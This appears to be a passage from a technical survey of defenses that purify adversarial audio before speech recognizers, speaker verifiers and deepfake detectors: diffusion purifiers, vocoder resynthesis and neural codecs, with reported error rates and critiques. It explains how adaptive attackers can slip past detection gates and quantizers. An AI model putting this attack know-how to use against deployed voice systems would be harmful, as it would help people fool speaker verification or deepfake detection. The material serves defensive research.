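1. Convert the waveform to a spectrogram, and store the phase, which records where each frequency is in its cycle.
2. Cut the spectrogram into squares of 256 × 256 values.
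3. Noise and denoise each square three times, each time with its own number of steps.
4. Take the frequencies below 2 kHz from one result, those from 2 to 4 kHz from another and those above 4 kHz from the last, and join them.
5. Combine the joined spectrogram with the stored phase, convert it back to a waveform, and run a conventional noise reducer.

Guo and colleagues split the spectrum because speech recognizers depend most on the strong resonances at low frequencies, and because an attacker who optimizes a waveform spreads the perturbation unevenly across frequencies. They chose 56 steps for the lowest band and 40 for each of the others. They concluded that low frequencies need stronger purification, but their search gives limited support for this. They fixed the top band at 40 steps and tried only 40 to 60 for the other two, so no setting could give the top band more noise than the rest.

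Guo and colleagues tested purification on 100 pairs of recordings and target sentences, with speech from TIMIT, a standard set of read sentences. They attacked each pair with Carlini and Wagner's method, with the auditory-masking attack of Qin and colleagues, and with SpecPatch, which adds a patch designed to work across different sentences. After purification, the average character error rate (CER) was about 10%, 5% and 20% respectively. They counted a purification as successful if the CER was below 25%, which gave success rates of 98%, 100% and 100%. No filter or conventional noise reducer exceeded 64%.

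A CER of 25% is a generous limit. Every purification counted as a success under SpecPatch, yet the recognizer still got about 30% of the words wrong. The conventional noise reducer also contributed substantially. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the CER before noise reduction was 20.7% even with diffusion steps tuned for that attack, while the general settings gave about 10% after noise reduction. All these figures are for attacked recordings, so they don't show how much WavePurifier damages an honest user's speech. The search for the best step counts also appears to have used the same attacked recordings as the final test, which would favor WavePurifier.

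Even so, a CER of 10% is far below the 52% or more that Kühne and colleagues got with the same attack on the same family of recognizer. Part of the gap may arise because TIMIT's studio recordings are easier than Common Voice's and the two groups used different versions of DeepSpeech. But WavePurifier's denoiser was also trained on full sentences, which probably matters more than the split into frequency bands.

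Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that exactly one amount of noise is best. They add two quantities. One is √ᾱ × ‖d‖, the distance between the clean and attacked versions after both have received the same noise. The other is Nie and colleagues' upper limit on the distance between the purified output and the clean original. More noise lowers the former and raises the latter, and the slope of the sum is zero when

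√ᾱ × ‖d‖ = C_δ / √(ᾱ × (1 − ᾱ)) + C_s

The proof fails for realistic constants. The fraction on the right is always at least 2 × C_δ, and C_δ is about 180 for a one-second recording, so ‖d‖ would have to be at least about 360. But even two opposite signals at full volume are only 253 apart, so the equation has no solution and the sum is smallest with no noise. The paper's graph shows a solution, but it sets C_δ to 0.1. WavePurifier doesn't depend on the proof, because Guo and colleagues chose its steps by experiment.

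The band-wise schedule brought little benefit in a later comparison. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* tested WavePurifier's schedule and a uniform one as preprocessing for three detectors of synthetic speech, with the same diffusion model for both. The sum of the EER on clean recordings and the average EER under three attacks was 13.1, 11.7 and 28.0 points for the three detectors with separate bands, and 12.6, 11.3 and 29.7 with uniform noise.

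Guo and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. Computing gradients through WavePurifier exhausted the memory of their 11-gigabyte graphics card, and they argued that an attacker with limited resources would run into the same problem. That argument applies to an attacker with one consumer card in 2024, but it is little evidence of how WavePurifier would hold up against someone with better hardware or a gradient surrogate.

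*DualPure* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) purifies short driving commands using both the waveform and frequency features. It first disrupts the waveform to weaken any perturbation, then runs an unconditional diffusion model on the frequency features that go to the classifier. Tan and colleagues report gains of about 6.3% under white-box attacks and 1.08% under black-box attacks. The design addresses a weakness of spectrogram purification, since Wu and colleagues' spectrogram purifier did much worse than their waveform purifier under long attacks. However, DualPure did very badly when another group used it on voices.

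### Giving the denoiser more than a noisy recording

AudioPure's denoiser estimates the speech from the noisy waveform alone. A conditional denoiser receives a second input that describes the speech it should produce.

Bai, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification*, used a spectrogram of the incoming recording as this second input. Their purifier, DAP, has the architecture of DiffWave. It takes the attacked waveform and its spectrogram and returns a waveform for the speaker verifier. Because both inputs come from the attacked recording, the perturbation can reach the output through either one. DAP's training data included recordings attacked with PGD, which AudioPure doesn't need.

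The paper describes adding noise to the attacked waveform and then denoising it, but the results suggest that the purifier adds much less noise than the denoiser's six noise levels imply, or none. Adding the full amount would leave speech at a level of 0.07 about 23 dB below the noise, and the denoiser would have to rebuild the waveform almost entirely from the spectrogram. But the purified output followed the original waveform closely, with a signal-to-distortion ratio of 11.5 dB.

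Bai, Zhang and Li tested DAP on 1,000 trials from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrity interviews, against attackers who didn't know about it. The attack budget was 30 steps on the 16-bit scale. They trained one version of DAP for 1,000 iterations and another for 80,000, and compared both with simply adding Gaussian noise. The table gives the EER in percent. BIM is an iterative attack much like PGD.

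| Defense | Clean | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 91.68 | 92.13 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 2.28 | 3.73 | 2.48 |
| DAP, 1,000 iterations | 2.51 | 3.34 | 2.32 |
| DAP, 80,000 iterations | 1.25 | 7.09 | 2.07 |

DAP and plain noise both reduce the EER from over 90% to a few percent. In a further test on the same verifier with 10 to 100 attack steps, noise gave a lower EER than DAP in six of eight cases, but DAP did better in all eight on a second verifier. A stronger argument for DAP is the quality of its output. On PESQ, a standard measure of perceived speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, it scored 3.12 and noisy recordings scored 1.56. Five listeners heard no difference from the original in 52% of cases, slight noise in 36% and significant noise in 12%. Sound quality doesn't matter if the recording is only used for verification, but it does if the system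 also transcribes or stores it.

Longer training halved the EER on clean speech but doubled it under PGD, even though DAP's training included PGD examples. The model may have learned to follow its spectrogram more closely, and so reproduced more of the perturbation along with the voice.

*Textual-Driven Adversarial Purification for Speaker Verification* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses text to guide a diffusion purifier, because earlier diffusion purifiers didn't generate good enough audio and ignored what the speaker was saying. An attack on a speaker verifier targets the voice and doesn't need to change the words, so a transcript of the attacked recording should be roughly correct and can help the denoiser restore the right sounds. The transcript contains almost nothing about whose voice to restore, so that information still has to come from the attacked audio. Text guidance would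 be much riskier for protecting a speech recognizer, because the attacker's aim there is to change the transcript.

*MDD* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the text but works on mel spectrograms. During training, the system hides parts of the spectrogram in addition to adding noise, so the model has to fill the gaps using the surrounding speech and the text. The system both detects and purifies adversarial speech.

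### Choosing the noise for each input

A purifier that adds the same amount of noise to every recording degrades honest users' speech unnecessarily and may add too little noise to remove a strong attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog that a classifier recognized after 60 steps of DiffPure but labeled a frog after the standard 100.

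Their method, SSNI, estimates how far an input lies from clean data, using the gradient of log p_t. This gradient points toward more probable data, and it tends to be longer for unlikely inputs. A diffusion model supplies it almost for free, since it equals −ε_θ / √(1 − ᾱ_t), a rescaled version of the noise estimate. SSNI averages the gradient over a range of low noise levels, takes its length g(x), and sets the number of steps to

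t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(g(x) − μ) / τ))

Here t* is the usual fixed step, μ is the average of g over 5,000 clean training images, τ controls how sharply the noise rises with g, and b allows some inputs to get more than t* steps. With t* = 100, τ = 20 and b = 0, an input gets 50 steps if its g equals μ, 73 if it is 20 above μ, and 95 if it is 60 above.

Sun and colleagues tested SSNI on images only, using an adaptive attack that took into account the rule for choosing t(x). On CIFAR-10, SSNI raised DiffPure's accuracy on clean images from 89.7% to 93.3%. Robust accuracy rose from 48.0% to 48.6%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, clean accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.3% and robust accuracy rose slightly more, from 30.3% to 33.7%. In speech, AudioPure has less room for such adjustments because it uses three steps by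 default instead of 100.

Deepfake detection makes the choice of noise harder. A deepfake detector looks for faint traces of speech synthesis, and its attacker perturbs a synthetic recording so that it passes as genuine. A purifier that moves audio toward natural speech may erase the same traces and so help the attacker. The detection-guided purifier, DGAP, reduces this risk by training its spectrogram diffusion model on both genuine and synthetic speech. It also avoids purifying most recordings:

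1. Purify a copy of the recording lightly.
2. Subtract the detector's score for this copy from its score for the original, where a higher score means more likely genuine.
3. If the difference is above a threshold, purify the original strongly and give the result to the detector. Otherwise, pass the original through unchanged.

This works because a successful attack depends on a delicate perturbation. Light purification disrupts the perturbation and moves the score back toward "synthetic", but it barely changes the score of an unattacked recording. The threshold is the average difference for unattacked recordings plus a chosen number of standard deviations.

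The tests used ASVspoof 2019, a standard set of genuine and synthetic speech, and assumed that attackers didn't know about the defense. The table gives the EER in percent for two of the three detectors. "Uniform" means the same diffusion model applied at the same strength to every recording. C&W is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the detector.

| Detector and defense | Clean | PGD, L-infinity | PGD, L2 | C&W |
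|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, none | 1.17 | 61.92 | 49.42 | 46.50 |
| AASIST, uniform | 4.11 | 9.17 | 10.42 | 5.75 |
| AASIST, DGAP | 1.83 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 2.08 |
| Res-TSSDNet, none | 2.17 | 57.49 | 50.08 | 38.47 |
| Res-TSSDNet, uniform | 4.50 | 26.26 | 21.46 | 27.86 |
| Res-TSSDNet, DGAP | 2.83 | 19.37 | 15.68 | 21.40 |

DGAP has a lower EER than uniform purification in every column, both on clean speech and under attack. Most of this improvement comes from the gate. On AASIST's development data, purifying every recording at DGAP's strong setting, 280 steps out of 1,000, gave an EER of 6.3% on clean speech and 24.4% under the L-infinity attack. With the gate, the same strength gave 2.3% and 9.3%. Most genuine speech bypassed the purifier and kept its high scores, so it remained easy to tell apart from the purified fakes.

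The gate also gives an adaptive attacker a new target. In a test with an identity surrogate and EOT, the attacker could keep the score difference just under the threshold, and the gate caught only about a third of attacked recordings, down from more than 90%. DGAP's EER on AASIST rose to 25.0%, compared with 26.7% for uniform purification and 16.7% for simple quantization, which rounds each sample to a coarser scale. On RawGAT-ST, the third detector, DGAP had an EER of 13.3% and uniform purification 14.2%. The test used 120 genuine and 120 synthetic recordings, so one recording changes the error rate by about 0.8 points, and DGAP's lead over uniform purification under attack could be due to chance. DGAP kept its advantage on clean speech. The attack ran for only 20 steps with eight random draws each, and a longer one might do more damage.

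Kühne and colleagues had used much the same signal to detect attacks on speech recognition. They transcribed each recording before and after two steps of purification, and flagged it if the CER between the two transcripts exceeded 57%. This caught 94% to 98% of attacked sentences. It also flagged 19% to 24% of clean sentences, as expected, since the purifier garbles clean speech. A gate like DGAP's would send all of those clean sentences through strong purification.

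### Defeating the attack and recovering the speaker

Defeating an attack on a classifier with few possible answers usually restores the right answer, but a purified voice may resemble neither the attacker's target nor the original speaker. In a study of attacks on voice cloning, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured both whether purification defeated the attack and whether it restored the original speaker's voice. The cloning systems take a short sample of someone's voice, reduce it to a speaker embedding, and speak any text in that voice. The attacker perturbs the sample so that the system speaks in another person's voice.

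Li and colleagues trained DiffWave on VoxCeleb2, a larger set of celebrity interviews, and otherwise used AudioPure's diffusion settings. They compared this purifier with adversarial training of the network that computes the embedding. They tested two attacks, one using PGD and the other using Adam, a standard optimizer for training neural networks. Neither attack took the purifier into account, but both allowed large perturbations, up to 5% of each recording's peak amplitude.

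For a conventional cloning system, the table shows how often the embedding of the attacked sample was closest to the attacker's target and how often it was closest to the right speaker. The last column gives the similarity between the cloned speech and the right speaker, where identical embeddings score 1.

| Defense | Attack | Attacker's target | Right speaker | Similarity of cloned speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
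| None | Adam | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| None | PGD | 100% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Diffusion purifier | Adam | 0.4% | 91.4% | 0.18 |
| Diffusion purifier | PGD | 2.3% | 84.0% | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | Adam | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0.36 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | PGD | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.33 |

The purifier stopped nearly every attack, but about 8% of the samples under the Adam attack and 14% under PGD ended up closest to a third person. Cloned speech from an unattacked sample had a similarity of 0.37 to the speaker, and purification recovered less than half of that, even when the right speaker was the closest match. On a second cloning system, built around a language model, the right speaker was the closest match in 89% and 92% of cases, and the cloned speech had about two-thirds to three-quarters of its normal similarity.

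Adversarial training preserved the voice far better, but it raised the embedding network's EER on clean speech from 0.96% to 4.63% and required retraining the cloning system. The purifier left the EER at 0.96%, largely because of a classifier in front of it. Li and colleagues found that clean speech quickly became less similar to its speaker as they added diffusion steps, so they trained a network to recognize attacked samples and let the rest bypass the purifier. It detected every attacked sample of the types it had trained on. They had not yet tested it on other attacks, and an adaptive attacker could target it just as DGAP's attacker targeted the gate.

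Purifiers can also weaken the protective perturbations that some people add to their recordings to stop others from cloning their voices. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by counting how often two speaker verifiers accepted cloned speech as the real person, using only voices that at least one verifier accepted when the recording was clean. With AntiFake protection, the two verifiers accepted 15% and 16% of clones. Purifying the recordings with AudioPure before cloning raised this to 40% and 45%, and WavePurifier raised it to 30% and 29%. DualPure lowered it to 4% and 1%, which suggests that it removed more of the voice than of the protection. AudioPure and WavePurifier also distorted the speaker embeddings, moving those of different speakers closer together and moving each recording's embedding away from that of its clean version.

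## Rebuilding the waveform from a spectrogram with a vocoder

A diffusion purifier such as AudioPure alters the incoming recording. A vocoder purifier keeps only the recording's mel spectrogram, then uses a vocoder, a model that generates a waveform from a spectrogram, to produce new audio for the protected model. Some systems, such as MDD, combine the two methods by cleaning the spectrogram with a diffusion model before a vocoder turns it into sound.

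### From waveform to spectrogram and back

The process has four steps:

1. Cut the waveform into short overlapping windows and split each one into frequencies with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). Every frequency in every window gets a magnitude, its strength, and a phase.
2. Discard the phases.
3. Add neighboring frequencies together into mel bands, often 80 of them, and take the logarithm of each sum.
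4. Generate a waveform that fits the resulting spectrogram.

Suppose the audio has 16,000 samples a second and a window of 1,024 samples starts every 256 samples. This gives 62.5 windows a second with 513 magnitudes each, or about 32,000 numbers, twice the number of samples. With so much overlap, the magnitudes in principle almost determine the waveform, even without the phases. Most of the loss comes from reducing the 513 magnitudes in each window to 80 mel bands, which leaves 80 × 62.5 = 5,000 numbers a second.

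That loss is greater at high frequencies. If the 80 bands cover 80 to 7,600 Hz, their centers are about 23 Hz apart at the bottom and 240 Hz apart at the top, while the STFT frequencies are 15.6 Hz apart throughout. The mel spectrogram therefore keeps nearly all the detail at low frequencies but merges about 15 STFT frequencies into each band at the top.

The older method for step 4 is the Griffin-Lim algorithm. It first estimates the full set of magnitudes from the mel bands, then builds a waveform using guessed phases. It computes the STFT of that waveform, keeps the new phases, restores the estimated magnitudes and repeats the process. Wu, Hsu and colleagues (2021) ran 100 rounds in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders*. The algorithm uses no knowledge of speech, and its output is usually somewhat distorted.

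A neural vocoder learns from recordings what speech sounds like. Parallel WaveGAN takes a mel spectrogram and random noise as long as the desired output, and turns the noise into speech in one pass. It is trained to match the original's STFT magnitudes at several window lengths and to produce audio that a second network, trained to distinguish generated audio from real audio, classifies as real. HiFi-GAN, which Bai and colleagues use as the fixed last stage of MDD, also generates the waveform in one pass but takes no noise, so a given spectrogram always produces the same waveform.

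Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) explained in *WaveGuard* why we might expect rebuilding speech from a mel spectrogram to protect against adversarial perturbations. The mel spectrogram follows human hearing, so it should keep the speech people perceive and may lose a perturbation they don't notice.

### Early results on identification and recognition

*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) put the vocoder Parallel WaveGAN in front of a network that identifies which of 40 speakers is talking. It trained the vocoder on VoxCeleb2 and used 1,283 test recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks. One attacker replaced the vocoder's gradient with a surrogate, and another computed the exact gradient through both the vocoder and the network.

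The table gives accuracy in percent under BIM, with L-infinity budgets on the −1 to 1 scale, and under Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W).

| Defense | Gradient | Clean | BIM, 0.0001 | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exact | 100 | 83.4 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Vocoder | Surrogate | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| Vocoder | Exact | 97.0 | 94.7 | 36.4 | 0.8 | 37.5 |
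| Gaussian noise | Exact | 98.0 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 96.9 |
| Noise, then vocoder | Exact | 95.8 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 92.8 |

At a budget of 0.01, the vocoder defense keeps accuracy at 99.5% when the attack uses the surrogate, but only 0.8% when it uses the exact gradient. The paper calls the surrogate test "adaptive" in some places and "non-adaptive" in others. "Non-adaptive" is the better label, because the 99.5% does not show robustness to an attack that uses the exact gradient.

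The surrogate probably failed because the vocoder generates new phases. To strengthen a tone, an attacker must add sound whose peaks line up with the tone's peaks. If the vocoder has shifted the tone by half a cycle, the gradient at its output leads the attacker to add sound that weakens the tone in the original recording. The result for another of Joshi and colleagues' defenses fits this explanation. That defense cleaned the spectrogram with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, without generating a new waveform. Under the same kind of surrogate attack at 0.01, its accuracy was only 12.7%.

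Joshi and colleagues recommend adding noise before the vocoder. This brought no consistent gain against the surrogate, but the combination did far better than the vocoder alone against the exact gradient. Noise alone, however, did better than the combination in every column of the table. Fine-tuning the network on noisy speech had made it more robust to the added noise. The adaptive attacks didn't include EOT, so a stronger attack could lower the figures for both defenses that use noise.

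The same group tested speech recognition in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021), attacking 100 LibriSpeech recordings with Qin and colleagues' auditory-masking attack. Without a purifier, DeepSpeech 2's output had a WER of only 5.1% measured against the attacker's phrase. Adding Parallel WaveGAN after the attack raised that figure to 101.8%, so the phrase was gone. DeepSpeech 2 recovered the speaker's own words only in part, with a WER of 48.0%. Espresso, a more accurate recognizer, reached 37.4%, or 15.8% after training on noisy speech.

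They also let the attacker optimize through the vocoder, using a DeepSpeech 2 trained on noisy speech. The WER for the speaker's words rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, while the WER for the attacker's phrase only fell from 102.4% to 93.0%. This suggests that the attacker could corrupt the transcript but rarely force the chosen phrase. The failure to force the phrase is less certain, because the attack ran for at most 125 steps, with settings chosen to defeat the undefended recognizers. Hussain and colleagues used 5,000 steps for a similar purpose.

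The vocoder also raised DeepSpeech 2's WER on clean speech from 10.9% to 14.1%. Much of this kind of increase seems to come from artifacts the recognizer wasn't trained on, rather than from lost words. The version trained on noisy speech had a WER of 17.0% with the vocoder, which fell to 11.3% when the training recordings had also gone through the vocoder.

### Weaker protection for speaker verification

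Vocoders protected speaker verification much less than speaker identification. Against an attack with a budget of 0.0001 and the exact gradient, Joshi and colleagues' vocoder kept identification accuracy at 94.7%, but the equal error rate (EER) in verification was 24.0%, compared with 3.1% on clean speech. At a budget of 0.001, the EER was 50% with or without the vocoder.

Wu, Hsu and colleagues found a similar weakness even when the attacker ignored the vocoder. They ran BIM on the 37,720 trials of the VoxCeleb1 test set, with budgets of 5 to 20, evidently measured in 16-bit quantization steps. The largest budget is about 0.0006 on the −1 to 1 scale, less than a third of the usual 0.002. The table gives the EER in percent.

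| Resynthesis | Clean | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 74.0 | 90.6 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 3.9 | 39.5 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 95.2 |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 3.8 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 88.4 |
| Parallel WaveGAN, mel spectrogram | 3.4 | 30.4 | 52.2 | 65.8 | 87.6 |

At a budget of 10, the verifier does no better than random scoring on the neural vocoder's output. Wu, Hsu and colleagues concluded that resynthesis doesn't work as a purifier for verification, and noted that this contrasts with Joshi and colleagues' identification results.

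Part of the contrast may come from the tasks. An identifier gives the right answer as long as the true speaker scores higher than the 39 others, so it can tolerate a weakened perturbation. A verifier compares scores across many pairs of recordings, and the attacker lowers the scores of genuine pairs and raises those of impostor pairs. The networks' training also differed, as Joshi and colleagues added noise and echoes to the training speech and Wu, Hsu and colleagues used no such augmentation.

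Griffin-Lim on the full spectrogram loses only the phases, and that alone nearly halves the EER at the smallest budget. Merging frequencies into mel bands lowers the EER further. The neural vocoder, although trained on speech, does no better than Griffin-Lim on the mel spectrogram, except for a slight improvement at the largest budget.

### Why a perturbation can survive resynthesis

Most speech models begin by computing acoustic features such as a mel spectrogram themselves. Write M for this computation, c for the rest of the model and V for the vocoder. If the purifier uses the same M, the model's output on purified audio is

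c(M(V(M(x + d))))

A perfectly faithful vocoder would produce a waveform with exactly the spectrogram it received, so that M(V(m)) = m. Such a waveform always exists, because the attacked recording x + d has that spectrogram. The expression then reduces to c(M(x + d)), the output without a purifier. The new audio could differ from the attacked recording in nearly every sample and still have the same effect on the model.

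This is an argument and not an experimental result, but the counts from earlier make it stronger. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the 5,000 spectrogram values with respect to the 16,000 samples. There are then at least 11,000 independent directions in which a tiny change to the waveform leaves the spectrogram unchanged. Resynthesis erases changes in those directions, but the attacker has no reason to make any. By the chain rule, the attacker's gradient is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the spectrogram, and Jᵀg has no component in any of the 11,000 directions. (L-infinity attacks follow only the sign of the gradient, which does spill into them, but to no effect on the model.)

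Any protection therefore has to come from differences between the purifier's spectrogram and the model's, or from errors the vocoder makes in reproducing the spectrogram it was given. Wu, Hsu and colleagues' vocoder used 80 bands and 50-millisecond windows, while their verifier used 64 bands and 25-millisecond windows, so the vocoder's spectrogram blurred some rapid changes that the verifier could detect. Hussain and colleagues were aware of the problem and relied on reconstruction errors. They found that estimating magnitudes and phases distorted the audio enough to change the features the recognizer computed from it.

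A neural vocoder's errors might also help the defender, since it has learned to produce natural speech and may make an unnatural spectrogram more natural. But it is trained to match spectrograms closely, so a better vocoder could well remove less of an attack. The verification results are consistent with this, as Parallel WaveGAN did less damage to clean speech than Griffin-Lim on the mel spectrogram and removed slightly less of the weaker attacks.

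In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) directly compared two neural vocoders by placing each in front of a DeepSpeech 2 model fine-tuned on that vocoder's output. They attacked with up to 100 steps of PGD, aiming for any wrong transcript. At an L2 budget of 1.5, MelGAN lowered the WER only from 87.9% to 84.2%, while Parallel WaveGAN lowered it from 85.6% to 39.2%. At a budget of 0.5, MelGAN raised the WER from 57.1% to 63.0%. Both vocoders start from a mel spectrogram, so compression to mel bands can't by itself explain Parallel WaveGAN's protection.

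Mehlman and colleagues suggest that Parallel WaveGAN did better because its noise input gives the attacker a slightly different gradient at every step. If so, averaging over several draws of the noise might remove much of the advantage. They reported testing this only for MelGAN with Gaussian noise added to the spectrogram before resynthesis. The added noise cut the WER from 84.2% to 52.4%, but an attacker who averaged over five draws raised it to 63.3%.

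They also compared the mel spectrograms of 100 clean recordings with those of their attacked versions and found that the perturbations were strongest at low frequencies. The mel bands are narrowest there, so the purifier's spectrogram keeps the most detail where the attack is strongest.

This evidence is indirect because error rates don't measure how much of a perturbation remains in the spectrogram after resynthesis. Attackers can also build perturbations directly in speech features, and researchers reported in June 2026 that these withstood several defenses designed for changes to the waveform.

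### Detecting attacks by the change in score

Resynthesis may leave the verifier's decision wrong and still change its score noticeably. Wu, Hsu and colleagues used this to detect attacks:

1. Score the incoming recording against the enrolled speaker, giving s.
2. Resynthesize the recording and score it again, giving s′.
3. Flag the recording if |s − s′| exceeds a threshold.

They set the threshold using only genuine speech, by choosing what share of it the system may wrongly flag, so the defender doesn't need examples of attacks. The table shows the percentage of attacked recordings detected when 1% of genuine ones are flagged, for the same attack budgets as before.

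| Resynthesis | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 15 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN | 81.6 | 94.8 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| Parallel WaveGAN, other training data | 70.2 | 88.8 | 94.4 | 98.0 |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 56.1 | 75.0 | 82.3 | 88.0 |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 56.4 | 70.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 |

The neural vocoder is the better detector, although Griffin-Lim purified about as well. Griffin-Lim distorts genuine recordings more, so their scores also change, and a higher threshold is needed to keep false alarms at 1%. With false alarms limited to 0.1% and a budget of 10, the neural vocoder detects 88.6% of attacks, while Griffin-Lim on the mel spectrogram detects 59.7%.

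With its threshold set for 1% false alarms, the detector flagged 0.97% of recordings with added Gaussian noise, so it doesn't simply react to noise. But it does depend on resynthesis disturbing the attack, since a perturbation that came through intact would leave the score unchanged. When a Gaussian smoothing filter replaced the vocoder, the detector caught 68.6% of attacks at a perturbation budget of 5 and only 34.5% at a budget of 20, both at 5% false alarms, presumably because the stronger perturbations survived the filter.

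For speech recognition, Hussain and colleagues' WaveGuard compares transcripts instead of scores. It flags a recording if resynthesizing it with Griffin-Lim changes too many characters in the transcript. It correctly classified all clean and attacked recordings for three attacks that targeted a chosen phrase, and 92% for an attack that used the same perturbation on every recording. None of these attacks took the detector into account.

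Hussain and colleagues built an adaptive attack to make both the original and the resynthesized recording produce the attacker's phrase. Treating resynthesis as the identity function when computing gradients failed here too, so they programmed a differentiable version of the whole process, including Griffin-Lim. With perturbations of up to 500 on the 16-bit scale, no resynthesized recording produced the exact phrase, and the detector still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly. Its accuracy fell to chance only when the average perturbation reached 2,461, which was plainly audible and about 30 times the size needed without a defense.

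This is the best result for a vocoder defense against an adaptive attack, but it applies only to attackers who want an exact phrase. It also depends on how useful the gradient was after many rounds of Griffin-Lim. Joshi and colleagues used an exact gradient through a single network pass and defeated the vocoder in speaker identification with a much smaller perturbation.

Wu, Hsu and colleagues left attackers who know about their detector to future work. Such an attacker would have to push s and s′ to the same wrong value, so that the recording passes both the verifier and the check. Vocoder purification collapsed in Joshi and colleagues' verification tests, which suggests that at least the second score is easy to control. DGAP's gate, which compares scores in much the same way, did poorly against an adaptive attacker.

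Later detectors still compare scores but produce the second recording differently. *LMD* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains a network on genuine speech to mask as much of the spectrogram as possible without changing the verifier's score. Masking then barely changes the scores of genuine recordings, but it should remove parts that an attack depends on. *Scalable Ensemble-based Detection Method against Adversarial Attacks for speaker verification* (2023) combines several purifiers and again sets its threshold using only genuine speech.

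Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) write in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* that comparing a verifier's scores before and after resynthesis had become the mainstream approach by 2025, but they also criticize it. These detectors usually assume that the attacker optimized against the same verifier that computes the two scores. An attacker without access to that verifier would build the perturbation on another one, and the scores may then change quite differently after resynthesis. In their tests, PGD perturbations built on one verifier fooled a different one between 11% and 78% of the time, depending on the pair. They also report that existing detectors do markedly worse on speech unlike the data used to develop them.

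## Rebuilding speech from the tokens of a neural codec

A perturbation can survive a vocoder as a small change to the mel spectrogram. A neural codec instead reduces speech to tokens, which are whole numbers from a limited range, so a recording can get the same tokens with the perturbation as without it. The decoder then produces the same audio in both cases, which means the purifier has removed the perturbation completely.

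### Encoder, quantizer and decoder

Engineers built neural codecs to transmit and store audio with as few bits as possible. Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues (2021), in *SoundStream*, introduced the design that later codecs such as EnCodec and DAC follow. It has three parts:

1. The encoder E, a neural network, turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors. SoundStream takes 24,000 samples a second and produces one vector for every 320 samples, or 75 a second.
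2. The quantizer replaces each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The token is the position of that entry in the list.
3. The decoder G, another network, turns the chosen entries back into a waveform.

A single codebook would have to be impossibly large. At 6,000 bits a second, each of the 75 vectors gets 80 bits, and a codebook that used all 80 would need 2⁸⁰ entries. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) splits the work into stages. With eight stages, each codebook needs only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries. Every stage codes the error that the previous one left:

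r_1 = E(x)

q_k = the entry of codebook k closest to r_k

r_{k+1} = r_k − q_k

After N stages, the decoder G converts the sum of the chosen entries into the new waveform, x̂ = G(q_1 + q_2 + … + q_N).

Training adjusts all three parts together, rewarding audio that matches the original and that a second network cannot distinguish from real recordings. Zeghidour and colleagues also varied the number of stages at random during training, so the same codec works with few or many, and a defender can choose N without retraining it. Kumar, Seetharaman and colleagues (2023), who introduced DAC in *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN*, observed that each further codebook adds finer detail.

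*High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) introduced EnCodec, which also produces 75 vectors a second and has up to 32 codebooks of 1,024 entries. With six codebooks, at 10 bits each, it passes on 6 × 10 × 75 = 4,500 bits a second. That is about one eighty-fifth of the bits in 16-bit audio at the same sampling rate, and less than one bit for each of the 5,000 numbers in the mel spectrogram of the previous section.

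### How quantization erases or magnifies a change

To illustrate how the quantizer affects a perturbation, we can use single numbers instead of vectors, with two codebooks, {−1, 0, 1} and {−0.3, 0, 0.3}.

| Input | First entry | Residual | Second entry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1 | −0.38 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.65 | 1 | −0.35 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.84 | 1 | −0.16 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.87 | 1 | −0.13 | 0 | 1.0 |

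If an attacker raises an input value from 0.62 to 0.65, the output doesn't change, because both values decode to 0.7. Raising 0.84 by the same 0.03 crosses a boundary at 0.85 and changes the output by 0.3, ten times the change in the input.

The quantizer erases most small changes and magnifies a few, and over many inputs these two effects balance. As the input rises from just above −0.15 to just above 0.85, the output jumps by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a total of 1. If inputs are spread evenly over that range, shifting one by 0.03 moves it across a boundary 9% of the time and changes the output by 0.03 on average.

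Quantization hurts an attacker who ignores the codec. The perturbation consists of many small changes that work together, and the quantizer turns them into scattered jumps in places the attacker didn't choose. An attacker who knows the codebooks can instead look for values close to a boundary between entries. With six codebooks and 75 vectors a second, the quantizer selects 450 entries every second, so some values are likely to be near a boundary.

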